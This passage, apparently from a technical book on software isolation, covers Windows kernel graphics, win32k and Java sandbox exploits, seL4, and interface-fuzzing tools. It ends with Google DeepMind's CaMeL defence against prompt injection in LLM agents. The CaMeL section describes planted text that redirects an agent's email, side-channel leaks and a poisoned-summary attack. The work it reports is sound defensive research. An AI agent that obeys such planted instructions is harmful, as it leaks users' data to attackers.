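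## Windows and microkernels: separation traded for speed

Every sandbox described so far relies on the *kernel*, the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode and controls memory and hardware. A North Korean group escaped Chrome's sandbox through a flaw in the Windows kernel, and the attackers behind Operation Triangulation took over the iPhone's kernel. Developers can also split the operating system itself, by keeping the kernel small and running services such as graphics and file storage as separate processes. Microsoft ran most of Windows NT's graphics code in a separate process until 1996, then moved it into the kernel because the separation slowed it down.

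### What a crossing costs

Suppose a program wants to draw a line, and the drawing code runs in another process:

1. The program writes its request into a message and calls the kernel.
2. The kernel delivers the message and switches to the graphics process, which has its own memory.
3. The graphics process checks the message, draws the line and calls the kernel to send a reply.
4. The kernel switches back to the program.

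Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, count four changes of processor mode and two changes of process when a program calls drawing code in a separate process and gets a reply. If the drawing code is inside the kernel, the same call takes two mode changes and no process changes. Copying data between processes slows the split version further.

The slowdown from separation depends on how often a program crosses the boundary. An OpenSSH login needs only a handful of requests, so the split made no measurable difference. A program that redraws a window can make hundreds of graphics calls a second. Separation can also use more memory, as in Chrome's Site Isolation, or more tokens, as in a split agent.

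### Windows NT 4.0

Up to version 3.51, Windows NT kept its window manager and its drawing library, called GDI, in a process named CSRSS. Microsoft's *MS Windows NT Kernel-mode User and GDI White Paper* explains why version 4.0 moved both into the kernel, along with the graphics drivers. Microsoft had already tried hard to speed up communication between programs and CSRSS. Each program thread had a paired thread in CSRSS, large items such as images went through shared memory, and programs sent drawing commands in batches. After three years of tuning, Microsoft believed it could not make this design any faster.

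On a 100-megahertz Pentium, a call to the separate process took 60 to 70 microseconds, while a call to the kernel took 4 to 5. After the move, PowerPoint displayed information 15 to 20 per cent faster, and a pinball game that had been virtually unplayable ran as well as on Windows 95. The move also saved between 256 kilobytes and 1 megabyte of memory. But Microsoft expected the whole system to be about as fast as before and to need about as much memory, because the new Windows 95-style desktop would use up much of the speed and memory gained.

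The white paper argued that security would not change, because the processor would still stop ordinary programs from writing to the graphics code's memory in the kernel. It also argued that a graphics failure had always been fatal, because Windows shut down whenever CSRSS crashed.

Both arguments deal with accidents. An attacker who takes over graphics code running in the kernel can read and change the memory of every program on the machine. The white paper acknowledged that faulty graphics code could now overwrite other parts of the kernel, but treated this only as a stability problem. The old boundary was weaker than it looks, though. Microsoft describes the graphics subsystem as a "specially privileged" application, so an attacker who took it over would already have gained a good deal.

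### Attacks on win32k

The code that Microsoft moved became a kernel component called win32k (*The Foundations of Microsoft Windows NT System Architecture*). Attackers who can already run a program on a Windows machine have often used flaws in win32k to gain full control of the machine. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) reports that win32k was the target of 75 per cent of the Windows zero-days detected in 2019 and 20 per cent (two out of ten) in 2021.

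One of those two, CVE-2021-1732, was a crossing at the interface. While carrying out a request, win32k sometimes calls back into the program that made it and waits for an answer, which makes its interface hard to secure. The attacker exploited this during a request to create a window. During the callback, the attacker's program called another function that made win32k interpret one field in the window's record as a position in kernel memory instead of an address in the program's own memory. When the callback ended, win32k stored the program's value there without checking whether the field's meaning had changed, which let the attacker read and write kernel memory out of bounds. Microsoft's first fix was incomplete, and attackers bypassed it with what became the first zero-day detected in 2022.

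*The Journey Of Hunting ITW Windows LPE 0day* (Jin, 2022) describes the tool that exploited CVE-2021-1732. Its operator gave it the ID of a running process, and the tool restarted that process with system privileges. The attackers had compiled it in May 2020, and Jin's team caught it that December. Jin counts 28 zero-days that attackers used to gain privileges on Windows between 2017 and 2021, most of them in the kernel.

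Stone attributes the fall in win32k's share to Microsoft's work to lock it down in Windows 10. Most of the 2019 attacks on it worked only against older versions of Windows, which were going out of use. Researchers still find flaws in win32k. The Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Windows win32full Improper Release Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (March 2026) describes one that lets a local attacker gain system privileges.

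### Moving code back out

We cannot tell from these figures how many attacks the 1996 decision made possible, because nobody knows how secure the separate process would have been. Fonts allow a fairer comparison, since Microsoft later moved the code that reads them out of the kernel. A font is a complicated file that a web page or document can supply, and before Windows 10 a malformed one could give an attacker control of the kernel. Windows 10 reads fonts for GDI in a separate process, fontdrvhost.exe, with a strict sandbox and almost no privileges (Microsoft, 2017).

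In March 2020, Microsoft disclosed that attackers were exploiting two flaws in Windows' code for an old Adobe font format. CERT-EU's *Remote-Code-Execution Vulnerabilities in All Versions of Windows* (2020) notes that the flaws affected both old and new versions, probably because fontdrvhost.exe shares code with the old kernel module. On Windows 7, that module ran in the kernel, and attackers could exploit it if a user merely previewed a malicious document. On recent versions of Windows 10, the same flaws gave attackers only a sandboxed process, and they would have needed another flaw to escape it. Moving the code out of the kernel greatly limited what attackers could do with the bugs, even though the bugs remained.

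The split also made Windows more convenient. Microsoft had been advising organisations to block fonts from outside the system folder, but blocking them made logos and icons disappear from many websites. It dropped that advice in 2017 because the sandbox had made the risk acceptable.

Drivers have been slower to leave the kernel. Windows Vista reduced the display-driver code there, according to Microsoft's *Benefits of the Windows Vista and later display driver model*. In *Preparing for what's next* (2025), Microsoft promises to significantly reduce kernel code for networking, cameras, printers, storage and audio over the coming years. Graphics drivers will stay in the kernel "for performance reasons", the same argument Microsoft made for NT 4.0. TweakPC's *Microsoft verlagert WLAN-Treiber aus dem Windows-Kernel* (2026) reports that Wi-Fi drivers are due to move out of the kernel in 2027,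 mainly to prevent crashes.

Antivirus programs can now also work outside the kernel. In November 2026, Microsoft's *What's next* announced that the interface they need was generally available in Windows 11. CrowdStrike, a large security company, plans to support it in early 2027 but describes it as a way to "augment" its existing protection in the kernel, so it is unclear how much kernel code the change will remove.

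Microsoft has also rewritten some graphics code inside the kernel in Rust. Underhill (2025), in *Rust Bug Triggers Windows 11 Kernel Crashes*, reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found a malformed image file that crashed Windows 11 through the new code. Rust programs stop when they detect certain errors, which prevents an attacker from using those errors to take control. If the graphics code ran in a separate process, stopping need only end that process, but in the kernel it crashes the whole machine.

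### Making messages fast

A *microkernel* takes separation much further than Windows NT ever did. It handles only the most basic functions, such as managing memory and passing messages, while drivers, file storage and networking run as separate processes called servers. Linux and Windows have *monolithic* kernels, which contain most of these services.

Microkernels were popular in the 1980s but slow. Liedtke's *Improving IPC by Kernel Design* (1993) reports that a typical one took 100 microseconds, or about 5,000 cycles, to deliver a short message on a 50-megahertz processor. Biggs and colleagues blame poor performance for failures such as IBM's Workplace OS, which cost $2 billion, and recall that some researchers thought microkernels were inherently slow.

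Liedtke cut the time to 5 microseconds, or 250 cycles, by designing the whole kernel around fast messages, from its architecture down to individual instructions. For example, a short message can travel in the processor's registers without passing through memory.

Microsoft's white paper nevertheless dismissed pure microkernels as too slow for any commercial system. Its figures work out to 6,000 to 7,000 cycles for a call to the separate graphics process and 400 to 500 for a call to the kernel. At Liedtke's speed, a request and a reply would have taken about 500 cycles. The comparison is rough, because Liedtke used a different processor and timed only short messages, but it suggests that most of the delay came from how NT passed messages rather than from the boundary itself.

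The overhead on modern machines appears to be small. *Why change the kernel ...?* (Heiser, 2025) considers a busy Linux system that handles 61,000 system calls a second. If each call required two round trips between processes at 1,000 cycles each, the switching would take 122 million cycles a second, which is 4 per cent of one 3-gigahertz core, or 1 per cent of a machine with four. Heiser assumes that Linux uses only a quarter of the machine's processor time, so its workload would grow by about 4 per cent. This estimate leaves out copying and checking data, and Heiser is a leading advocate of microkernels.

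### The proof of seL4

Because a microkernel is small, its developers can try to prove that it has no bugs. The microkernel seL4, a descendant of Liedtke's work, has about 9,000 lines of code, while Linux had about 26 million in 2018. The developers of seL4 wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do and proved that its code does that, with a computer checking every step. Further proofs show that the kernel stops a process from reading or changing data without permission. A process shows that it has permission by presenting a capability, as Hardy proposed.

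The proof assumes that the hardware works as documented, that the boot code and a small amount of hand-written assembly code are correct, and that devices able to write directly to memory are under control. The proofs of confidentiality do not cover leaks through timing, such as those Spectre uses. They also do not cover the servers that run on top of the kernel, or whether a system's designer gave each server the right capabilities.

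An attacker can defeat a proved kernel by breaking one of these assumptions. Biggs and colleagues describe a flaw in an Android phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to an internal connection that also led to the chip holding the phone's start-up code, and the phone did not check that code for a valid signature. An attacker who compromised the driver could replace the start-up code and take control before the kernel started.

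### 115 Linux flaws, reconsidered

Biggs and colleagues asked how much harm Linux's worst security flaws could still have done if Linux had been built on a microkernel. They took all 115 Linux CVEs rated critical by late 2017, meaning a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. They imagined an operating system built on seL4 with all of Linux's functions, running a bug-free application that handles something sensitive and needs the network, stored files and the display. For each flaw, they assumed the worst effect its description allowed and asked whether it could still harm the application. Two of them judged every flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements.

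Three descriptions were too vague to classify. The other 112 came out as follows:

| Effect of a microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Application unaffected | 33 | 29% |
| Application unaffected, but only if the kernel is proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Application loses a service, such as the network | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can read or alter data in a service the application uses | 43 | 38% |
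| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

The study describes the first two groups, 40 per cent of the flaws, as "eliminated" and concludes that 96 per cent of all the flaws would no longer be critical. "Contained" would be more accurate for the first group. One flaw in that group was in a driver for wireless USB devices, where a crafted packet could run an attacker's code in the Linux kernel. On a microkernel, the attacker could still take over the driver but would gain little more than the ability to communicate with the Wi-Fi server. The second group consists of mistakes in work that any kernel must do, such as managing memory, so only the proof rules them out.

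The largest group fits Bernstein's objection to privilege separation. A compromised file server cannot take over the machine, but it can read the files, just as qmail's outgoing mail program can read the mail. The study assumes that a careful application would encrypt its data, but acknowledges that most existing applications do not. The scores depend heavily on this assumption. The paper's text rates one file-system flaw as a threat only to availability, because the application could have encrypted its files, but the results table also lists the flaw as a threat to confidentiality and integrity.

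The comparison also favours microkernels because it sets a real system, with its known bugs, against an imaginary one whose servers add no bugs of their own. Real servers would have to check messages from other processes that might be hostile, and such checks failed in the cases of Chrome's −2 handle and the iPhone's CommCenter. The paper does address whether services can be isolated properly, and rates this threat to its conclusions low to medium, citing existing microkernel systems such as QNX.

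They also had a stake in the answer. Heiser, writing as microkerneldude in *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), says he spent about 25 years improving microkernels, culminating in seL4. Nobody outside the group checked the classifications. The sample is also uneven. Of the 115 flaws, 74 have CVE numbers from 2016 or 2017, so the sample partly reflects where people were looking in those two years. The authors estimate the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, but that estimate doesn't account for any of these problems.

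The broad finding is still credible because many of the flaws were in drivers that did not need the kernel's full powers, but the exact shares are much less certain.

### A helicopter with a captured camera

In 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers had rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer on top of seL4 and put the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux, in its own partition. DARPA gave a team of professional attackers full control of that partition. They could crash the camera software, but they could not break out of the partition or interfere with the flight.

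The attackers already controlled the exposed part when the exercise began, so it tested P(R | E) directly, which the public records of Chrome and iMessage do not allow. Only one team took part, and its time was limited, so a failure to escape does not prove that escape was impossible. The helicopter was also easier to divide than a desktop computer, because its designers knew in advance every program it would run and every message those programs needed to exchange, whereas Windows has to support whatever its users install.

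## Interface bugs: programs split after they were written, and the Java sandbox

The helicopter's designers could list every message its programs would exchange. By contrast, developers who split an existing program inherit hundreds of function calls between parts whose programmers never expected one part to attack another. Within a single program, a function has little reason to check a length or memory address that another function gives it, because hostile code in the same memory could do damage directly. After a split, an attacker who controls one part can use any such value to attack another. *SoK* (2024), a survey of ways to divide software, calls checking everything that crosses a boundary *interface safety* and treats it as a key problem of the approach.

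### A length that nobody checks

ImageMagick, a program for converting and editing images, uses a library called libghostscript to read PostScript files. The library is notorious for serious vulnerabilities, so a research tool called Cali moves it into a separate process. Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, show how a captured library could still take over ImageMagick:

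1. When libghostscript has a message to report, it calls a function in ImageMagick.
2. It supplies three values: where to store the message, where the message is now, and how many bytes long it is.
3. ImageMagick copies that many bytes to that place without properly checking any of the three.

If ImageMagick has reserved 100 bytes for the message and the attacker gives a length of 5,000, ImageMagick overwrites the next 4,900 bytes of its own memory. The attacker can also supply a different destination, and so write anywhere in ImageMagick's memory as often as they like. Before the program was split, this function gave an attacker no new power, because a captured library could already write anywhere in that memory.

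A hostile library can also call functions in the wrong order, for instance using an object before the program has set it up. If the two sides share memory, the library can change a value after the program has checked it but before the program uses it. It can also return a null pointer where the program expects a valid one. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (2026) gives an example in which a sandboxed video decoder returns a null pointer and crashes FFmpeg, the program that called it.

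### ConfFuzz: one half of a program attacks the other

To find out how common such bugs are, Lefeuvre and colleagues built ConfFuzz. It is a *fuzzer*, a tool that feeds a program altered data until something breaks. Most fuzzers alter what comes in from outside, but ConfFuzz alters what passes between two parts of the same program:

1. It reads the program's debugging information to find the functions at the chosen interface and the type of each value.
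2. It runs the program on an ordinary task, such as converting an image, and intercepts the calls between the two parts.
3. It treats one part as malicious and changes what that part sends. It may replace an address with an invalid one, set a number to its maximum or alter bytes in a shared object.
4. A memory checker reports when the other part crashes.
5. ConfFuzz discards duplicates and cases where the "malicious" part only crashed itself, then looks for the smallest set of changes that causes each crash.

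A compromised library may attack the application, or a compromised application may attack a library that protects secrets.

The researchers tested 25 applications and 36 possible interfaces, in 39 combinations. ConfFuzz produced 15,371 crashes, which came down to 629 distinct bugs. Only three combinations had none. The table gives a selection:

| Program and component | Functions exercised | Distinct bugs |
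|---|---|---|
| libxml2's own tests, interface for writing XML | 47 of 47 | 0 |
| Okular and its PDF library, libpoppler | 24 of 379 | 9 |
| ImageMagick and libtiff | 13 of 43 | 14 |
| ImageMagick and libpng | 17 of 77 | 44 |
| Apache web server and its Markdown module | 1 of 1 | 71 |
| GPG and its encryption library, libgcrypt | 15 of 95 | 105 |

The size of an interface did not predict the number of bugs; the correlation was below 0.1. Apache's module interface has only one function, but it passes the module a record of the current web request with more than 75 fields. Over 60 per cent of these fields are pointers, many leading to other complicated objects such as the server's own data and locks. The Markdown module uses a separate library for the conversion. When the researchers put the boundary around that library instead, they found less than a fifth as many bugs, even though its interface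 has four functions.

Shared control of memory was another sign that an interface would have bugs. Of the GPG bugs, 77 could corrupt the allocator, the code that keeps track of which memory is in use. libxml2's writing interface had no bugs because the program only gives the library data to write and uses nothing that comes back. The interface that the login tool su uses to send log entries to an audit library also had none.

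An isolated secret can leak without memory corruption. At least eight studies have put OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, or its keys behind a boundary. One of OpenSSL's internal encryption functions takes three addresses, for the data, the result and the key. An attacker outside the boundary can pass the secret key's address as the data address and supply their own key. The function, acting as a confused deputy, then encrypts the secret key and returns it in a form the attacker can decrypt. The isolated part can prevent this by keeping its own record of where the keys are. OpenSSH's monitor avoids the problem because the packet reader submits only a value to sign.

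Most of the boundaries where ConfFuzz found the 629 bugs do not exist in any product, so these are the bugs attackers would find if developers split the programs there and changed nothing else. That is a realistic worry, because 16 of the 39 combinations match splits that researchers had proposed for 12 tools, and only two of those tools protect against any of these bugs. Some of the bugs only cause a crash, but more than three quarters of the combinations had at least one that let the attacker write to the victim's memory. The count also misses bugs, because ConfFuzz tested only part of most interfaces and did not look for leaked data or for values changed after a check.

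It did find one bug in a split that people use, in the web server Nginx, which has a privileged master process and less privileged workers. When a worker crashes, the master releases any locks the worker held. An attacker who controlled a worker could therefore corrupt a lock, crash the worker and make the master follow a false address. The flaw was about ten years old but had little impact, because the master would overwrite only bytes that happened to match the worker's process ID.

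### RLBox: making the compiler demand the checks

Firefox relies on dozens of outside libraries to decode images, sound and fonts. While isolating some of them for *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) made many interface mistakes, which they often noticed only after building a tool to catch them. In one example from the paper, the JPEG library passes Firefox the number of bytes to skip in a file. Firefox checks that this number is no larger than the number of bytes left, then moves its reading position by that amount. A negative number passes the check and moves the position backwards, possibly out of the buffer.

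Their tool, RLBox, uses the type system of C++. Every value has a type, such as whole number or text, and the compiler rejects code that uses a value of the wrong type. RLBox gives each value from a sandboxed library a special *tainted* type. Firefox's code may copy a tainted number or add to it, and the result is tainted too. But the code cannot base a decision on the number until it has been checked by a *validator*, a short function written by a developer. If the developer forgets to write one, Firefox does not compile. In the JPEG example, the validator would check that the number is between zero and the number of bytes left.

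RLBox itself ensures that any address from the library points into the library's own memory, and it rejects attempts to pass the library an address in Firefox's memory. It also makes a private copy of a value in shared memory before the validator runs, so the library can't change the value afterwards.

The researchers isolated six libraries this way. RLBox identified 100 places where Firefox needed to validate a value, and 35 different validators covered them, most of them two to four lines long. Adapting a library took a little over two days on average. Pages loaded 3 per cent more slowly when each library ran in a sandbox within Firefox's own process, and 13 per cent more slowly when it ran in a separate process, where each call between Firefox and the library takes longer.

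RLBox cannot check whether a validator is correct, and Narayan and colleagues assume that it is. They found writing validators the hardest part of the work, because a developer must know what each value means to know which values are safe. Lefeuvre and colleagues raise the same problem, though they considered RLBox the most comprehensive defence available at the time.

Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) announced that Firefox would use RLBox to isolate five libraries on all its platforms. RLBox translates each library into WebAssembly, a format whose rules keep code within a fixed region of memory, and then into native code that stays within the same limits. Mozilla wrote that, if it had done this right, even a zero-day in one of the libraries "should pose no threat to Firefox". Mozilla also began to pay researchers who could escape the sandbox without a bug in the library. Its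 *RLBox sandboxing* page now lists six libraries, but notes that some builds of Firefox turn the isolation off.

In 2026 the AI-assisted search of Firefox found an escape from RLBox. Mozilla traces it to a gap in the logic that verifies values as Firefox copies them out of the RLBox sandbox. The memory boundary worked, and the 2020 design had left the risk in these checks. An attacker who used the escape would still be confined by the separate sandbox around the page's process.

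The choice of which libraries to isolate matters as much as the checks. An attacker who takes over an image decoder can change how some images look, which comes close to meeting Bernstein's test for harmless code. Narayan and colleagues see little point in isolating the JavaScript engine from the rest of the page, because an attacker who controls the engine already controls the page.

### Java: a boundary through the whole class library

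Java's sandbox had a far wider interface. Web pages could once include *applets*, Java programs that the browser downloaded and ran. The attacker wrote the applet, so he didn't have to take over a program first. The applet ran in the same process as Java's class library, the large body of trusted code that Java programs use to open files, draw windows and so on. The security boundary ran between the applet and the library, and a component called the Security Manager controlled what the applet could do.

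It did so by *stack inspection*. While a program runs, Java keeps a call stack, a list of the functions that have started but not finished. If an applet calls a library function that tries to open a file, Java checks every caller on the list. The library has permission but the applet does not, so Java blocks the attempt. This prevents an applet from using the library's permissions just by calling it.

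Sometimes the library must use its own permissions on behalf of a caller that lacks them. For example, when a program asks for the local time, the library has to read a file of time zones. The library function can then call doPrivileged, which tells Java to stop the inspection at that function and ignore earlier callers. A programmer who adds this call is asserting that the operation is safe for any caller to trigger. Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486*, a proposal from Java's developers, counts more than 1,000 library methods that had to check permissions and more than 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges. An error in any of these methods could let a program escape the sandbox.

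### A decade of Java exploits

*An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, 2016) collected 87 public exploits. Removing duplicates and exploits that did not run left 61, of which 56 bypassed the sandbox completely.

Confused deputies played a part in 22 of the 61. They worked because some library methods skipped the full inspection and looked only at their immediate caller. One such method, Class.forName, loads a piece of code by name, including internal code that applets must not use. The flaw CVE-2012-5088 let an applet reach it as follows:

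1. The applet asks Java for a *method handle*, an object that stands for a method, and chooses Class.forName.
2. It passes the handle and the name of a forbidden class to a library method that runs whatever handle it receives.
3. Class.forName takes the library method to be its caller, sees that it is trusted, and loads the class.

Exploits of this type then typically used the forbidden class to create a new class that had every permission and so could switch off the Security Manager.

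Only four exploits abused library code that raised its privileges explicitly. Holzinger and colleagues suggest that explicit grants are easier to control than implicit ones, where a method gains privileges based only on what appears to have called it. Developers can search the code for explicit grants, but may not realise that an implicit one exists.

Java's forbidden classes also complicate Hardy's case for capabilities. An applet that obtained an object of such a class could use it without further checks, much as the holder of a capability can. More than half of the exploits used these classes directly. A capability offers no protection if trusted code can be tricked into handing it over. Java also had more to guard over time, as the number of forbidden packages, or groups of classes, rose from four in Java 1.7.0 to 47 in a 2016 version of Java 8.

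The sample cannot show how often the sandbox worked, because it includes only successful exploits, and 52 of the original 87 came from one research company. But Java was criminals' leading means of attack in 2013 and 2014, according to Fraunhofer IEM, one of the institutes behind the study. Vendors often fixed only the reported hole, so attackers could replace the blocked step of an exploit with a similar one.

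### Why Java's developers gave up the sandbox

OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) marked the Security Manager for removal. Java 1.0 had only eight core packages, so its developers could realistically check every sensitive operation. Later versions had dozens of permissions, and a program could sometimes combine several harmless operations into one that should have needed a stronger permission. Application developers had to list every permission their program and its libraries needed, and the checks slowed programs down. According to Mullan and Buckley, most of the few applications that enabled the Security Manager granted their code every permission.

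By then browsers no longer ran applets, so the main reason for the sandbox had gone. JDK 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager, and Java will not start with it turned on. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* says a future release will also remove the Security Manager's programming interface. Java's developers give the effort of maintaining it and its lack of use as their reasons, not the exploits. They recommend confining the whole Java process from outside, with containers or operating system sandboxes. That moves the boundary to a smaller interface that many more people maintain.

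### What makes an interface defensible

An interface is easier to defend if the trusted side can check each value against the records it keeps, or from the value alone. Firefox can check a count of bytes to skip this way. Apache cannot do the same for a request record full of pointers, because the record's correct contents depend on what the server has done so far. Nor can the controller in Willison's pattern check free text from a quarantined model this way. Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend hiding an object like Apache's request record behind a few functions that check each operation. If that is impossible, they say, the boundary is probably in the wrong place.

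Some data needs no check because it can do no harm whatever its value. For example, RLBox lets Firefox use decoded pixels directly. Designers can therefore make an interface safer by changing what the trusted side does with a value, as well as by checking it.

Requests for action also need a clear source of authority. Java inferred that authority from the call stack, and the isolated OpenSSL function accepted any address as a key. A short list of narrow requests helps, but OpenSSH's monitor still accepted a request too early, and Chrome's typed messages let through a value of −2. Developers must also be able to review every check whenever the program changes. That is feasible for 35 validators but was not for more than 2,000 Java methods.

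## CaMeL: a planning model that never reads untrusted data

Willison's two-model pattern fixes an agent's actions in advance but not the values those actions use, so text planted in the meeting notes could make the agent send Bob's document to an attacker. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the Google DeepMind paper on CaMeL. CaMeL keeps the two models but also tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks both before a tool uses the value.

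### A program instead of a conversation

The privileged model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes the whole plan as a short Python program. Willison notes that CaMeL uses Python because language models already write it well. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program piece by piece. It accepts only part of the language. For example, a plan can't define its own functions, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026).

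The program calls the quarantined model like any other function. The model takes a question, some data and a required format for the answer, such as an email address, and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable.

Every value carries a record of its sources and its permitted readers. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar event. The user and the invited guests may read it, and its description counts as trusted only if the user wrote it. When the program computes a new value, the interpreter derives its record from the records of everything used to compute it.

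The CaMeL paper calls these records capabilities, but a capability in Hardy's sense is a token that authorises its holder to use a file. CaMeL's record is only information for the interpreter to check.

CaMeL checks each tool call against the tool's policy, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. One policy for a banking assistant lets it change the account password only if the new password comes from a trusted source. When a policy denies a call, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it.

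The design may also improve privacy. The company that hosts the privileged model sees only the request, so a user could run a smaller quarantined model on their own computer and keep their emails there.

### Sending Bob the document

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that its name and Bob's address are in the notes. A simplified plan might look like this:

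```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", notes, EmailAddress)
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, Text)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose also that the user has already shared the notes and the document with Bob, and that the policy for send_email requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the contents. If nobody has tampered with the notes, the request runs as follows:

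1. The interpreter fetches the notes and records that they come from a file other people can edit.
2. The quarantined model extracts Bob's address and the document's name. Both inherit the notes' record, so both count as untrusted.
3. The interpreter fetches the document, whose permitted readers include Bob.
4. The policy finds Bob's address among the readers, and the interpreter sends the email.

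Suppose an attacker has planted text in the notes that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address in step 2. The plan doesn't change, but the policy check fails in step 4 because the recipient isn't allowed to read the document. The interpreter then stops and prompts the user. This is a contained attack, because the attacker changed the quarantined model's output but gained nothing from it.

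The outcome depends on what the user shared beforehand. If Bob did not yet have access to the document, the legitimate request would trigger the same question as the attack, and the user would have to notice the wrong address to catch the attack. The planted text could also name a different document that Bob is allowed to read, and this policy would let CaMeL send it. The policy limits who receives the data but does not check whether the notes are true.

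*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "CaMeL-secure" if it has control-flow integrity and enforces a given set of policies on every tool call. Untrusted data may still determine which of the program's existing branches runs.

### Results on AgentDojo

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a travel site, a bank and the chat service Slack. It has 97 user tasks, which combine with planted instructions to make 629 attack cases. In the latest version of the paper, CaMeL completes 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes these figures to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It also reports that CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times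 as many output tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an earlier figure of 67 per cent for task completion.

The loss is much larger with a weaker planner. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare an undefended agent with CaMeL, both using the older model GPT-4o. They ran the undefended agent themselves but took CaMeL's results from its designers, because they could not fully reproduce those results.

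| GPT-4o on AgentDojo | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Utility without attacks | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Utility under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attack success rate | 57.7% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's utility barely changes under attack, while the undefended agent often carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Later reruns have found even lower utility for CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), for example, it completed 29 of 97 tasks.

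The claim that no attack succeeded applies only to attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, discuss two attacks that the benchmark counted as successful in the designers' evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment following the instructions in a document, which the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent merely quoted hotel reviews containing the text the benchmark checks for.

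Garby and colleagues also estimated how much of the protection comes from planning before reading. In 97 of 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call that would not appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance should defeat the attack without any policy. In the other 47, the plan could already contain the calls the attacker needed.

The first group was not entirely safe. With policies switched off, one planner was asked to follow a file's instructions precisely. It wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, which let whoever controlled the file choose which tools to call.

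All of these tests use a fixed set of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that twelve defences that relied on the model or on filters also looked strong in such tests, but attackers who knew the defence then broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. They think CaMeL's interpreter is probably harder to break, because an attacker cannot persuade ordinary software to ignore a rule, but nobody has yet tested it against such attackers.

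### Leaks, false summaries and tired users

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that an agent can reveal a secret without passing it to a tool. They built two working attacks of this kind, called side-channel attacks, against their own system. In the first, an outside request depends on private data. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that contacts a website as many times as a secret number specifies. Each request is harmless on its own, but the website's owner can learn the number by counting them. In the second, an error stops the agent only if the secret has a certain value, so an observer can learn about the secret by seeing whether the agent carried on.

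For these two cases, CaMeL has a strict mode that treats everything inside a branch or loop as derived from the value that controls it. Each request in the loop then carries the secret's record, so the policy can block it. The designers also discuss a timing leak, which requires a clock, but *PolicySniff* (2026) notes that the interpreter doesn't provide one.

CaMeL does not aim to prevent misleading text. A poisoned document can produce a false summary, and no policy stops that summary from being shown to the user. Tallam and Miller describe a PDF with a hidden instruction for the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If the summary repeats that instruction, the user may obey it.

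CaMeL still requires users or administrators to write policies, keep them up to date and respond to approval prompts. Its designers warn of "user fatigue", which Willison had also feared would result from asking users to approve every action. Such prompts are hard to avoid when a stranger's text has to influence an action, as when a user asks the assistant to add any meeting requests in their email to their calendar. Narisetty and colleagues consider it an open problem which tasks of this kind can be made secure.

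### What has to be correct

CaMeL's central promise is that an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model's answers still cannot make the agent act outside its plan and policies. Developers don't have to estimate how well that model resists prompt injection, but they do have to rely on several other things:

- *The user's request.* If an attacker persuades the user to paste in a malicious instruction, the privileged model reads it directly.
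- *The privileged model.* It must understand the request and write a plan that carries it out.
- *The tools.* They must work as described, and someone must label their outputs correctly.
- *The interpreter.* It must update the records correctly through every operation.
- *The policies.* They must forbid what the user would not want.

The first three are explicit assumptions of this line of work, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Narisetty and colleagues expect deployments to fail at labelling, because a developer has to decide which parts of an email or web page to trust. Tallam and Miller worry more about the policies, since a company with hundreds of tools would have hundreds of policy functions, with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Java's developers had a similar burden with their permission checks and eventually abandoned them.

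CaMeL's security guarantee also covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail when one CaMeL agent includes untrusted text in a request to another, because the second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user.

CaMeL's designers argue for their guarantee from the structure of the system. Unlike seL4's developers, who did this for their kernel, they did not prove that the interpreter's code enforces the guarantee. They called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

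### Flaws in the interpreter, and a proof

Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter loses track of some values. Their main example adapts a leak known since the 1970s. Suppose an account balance is secret, and a program contains these lines:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

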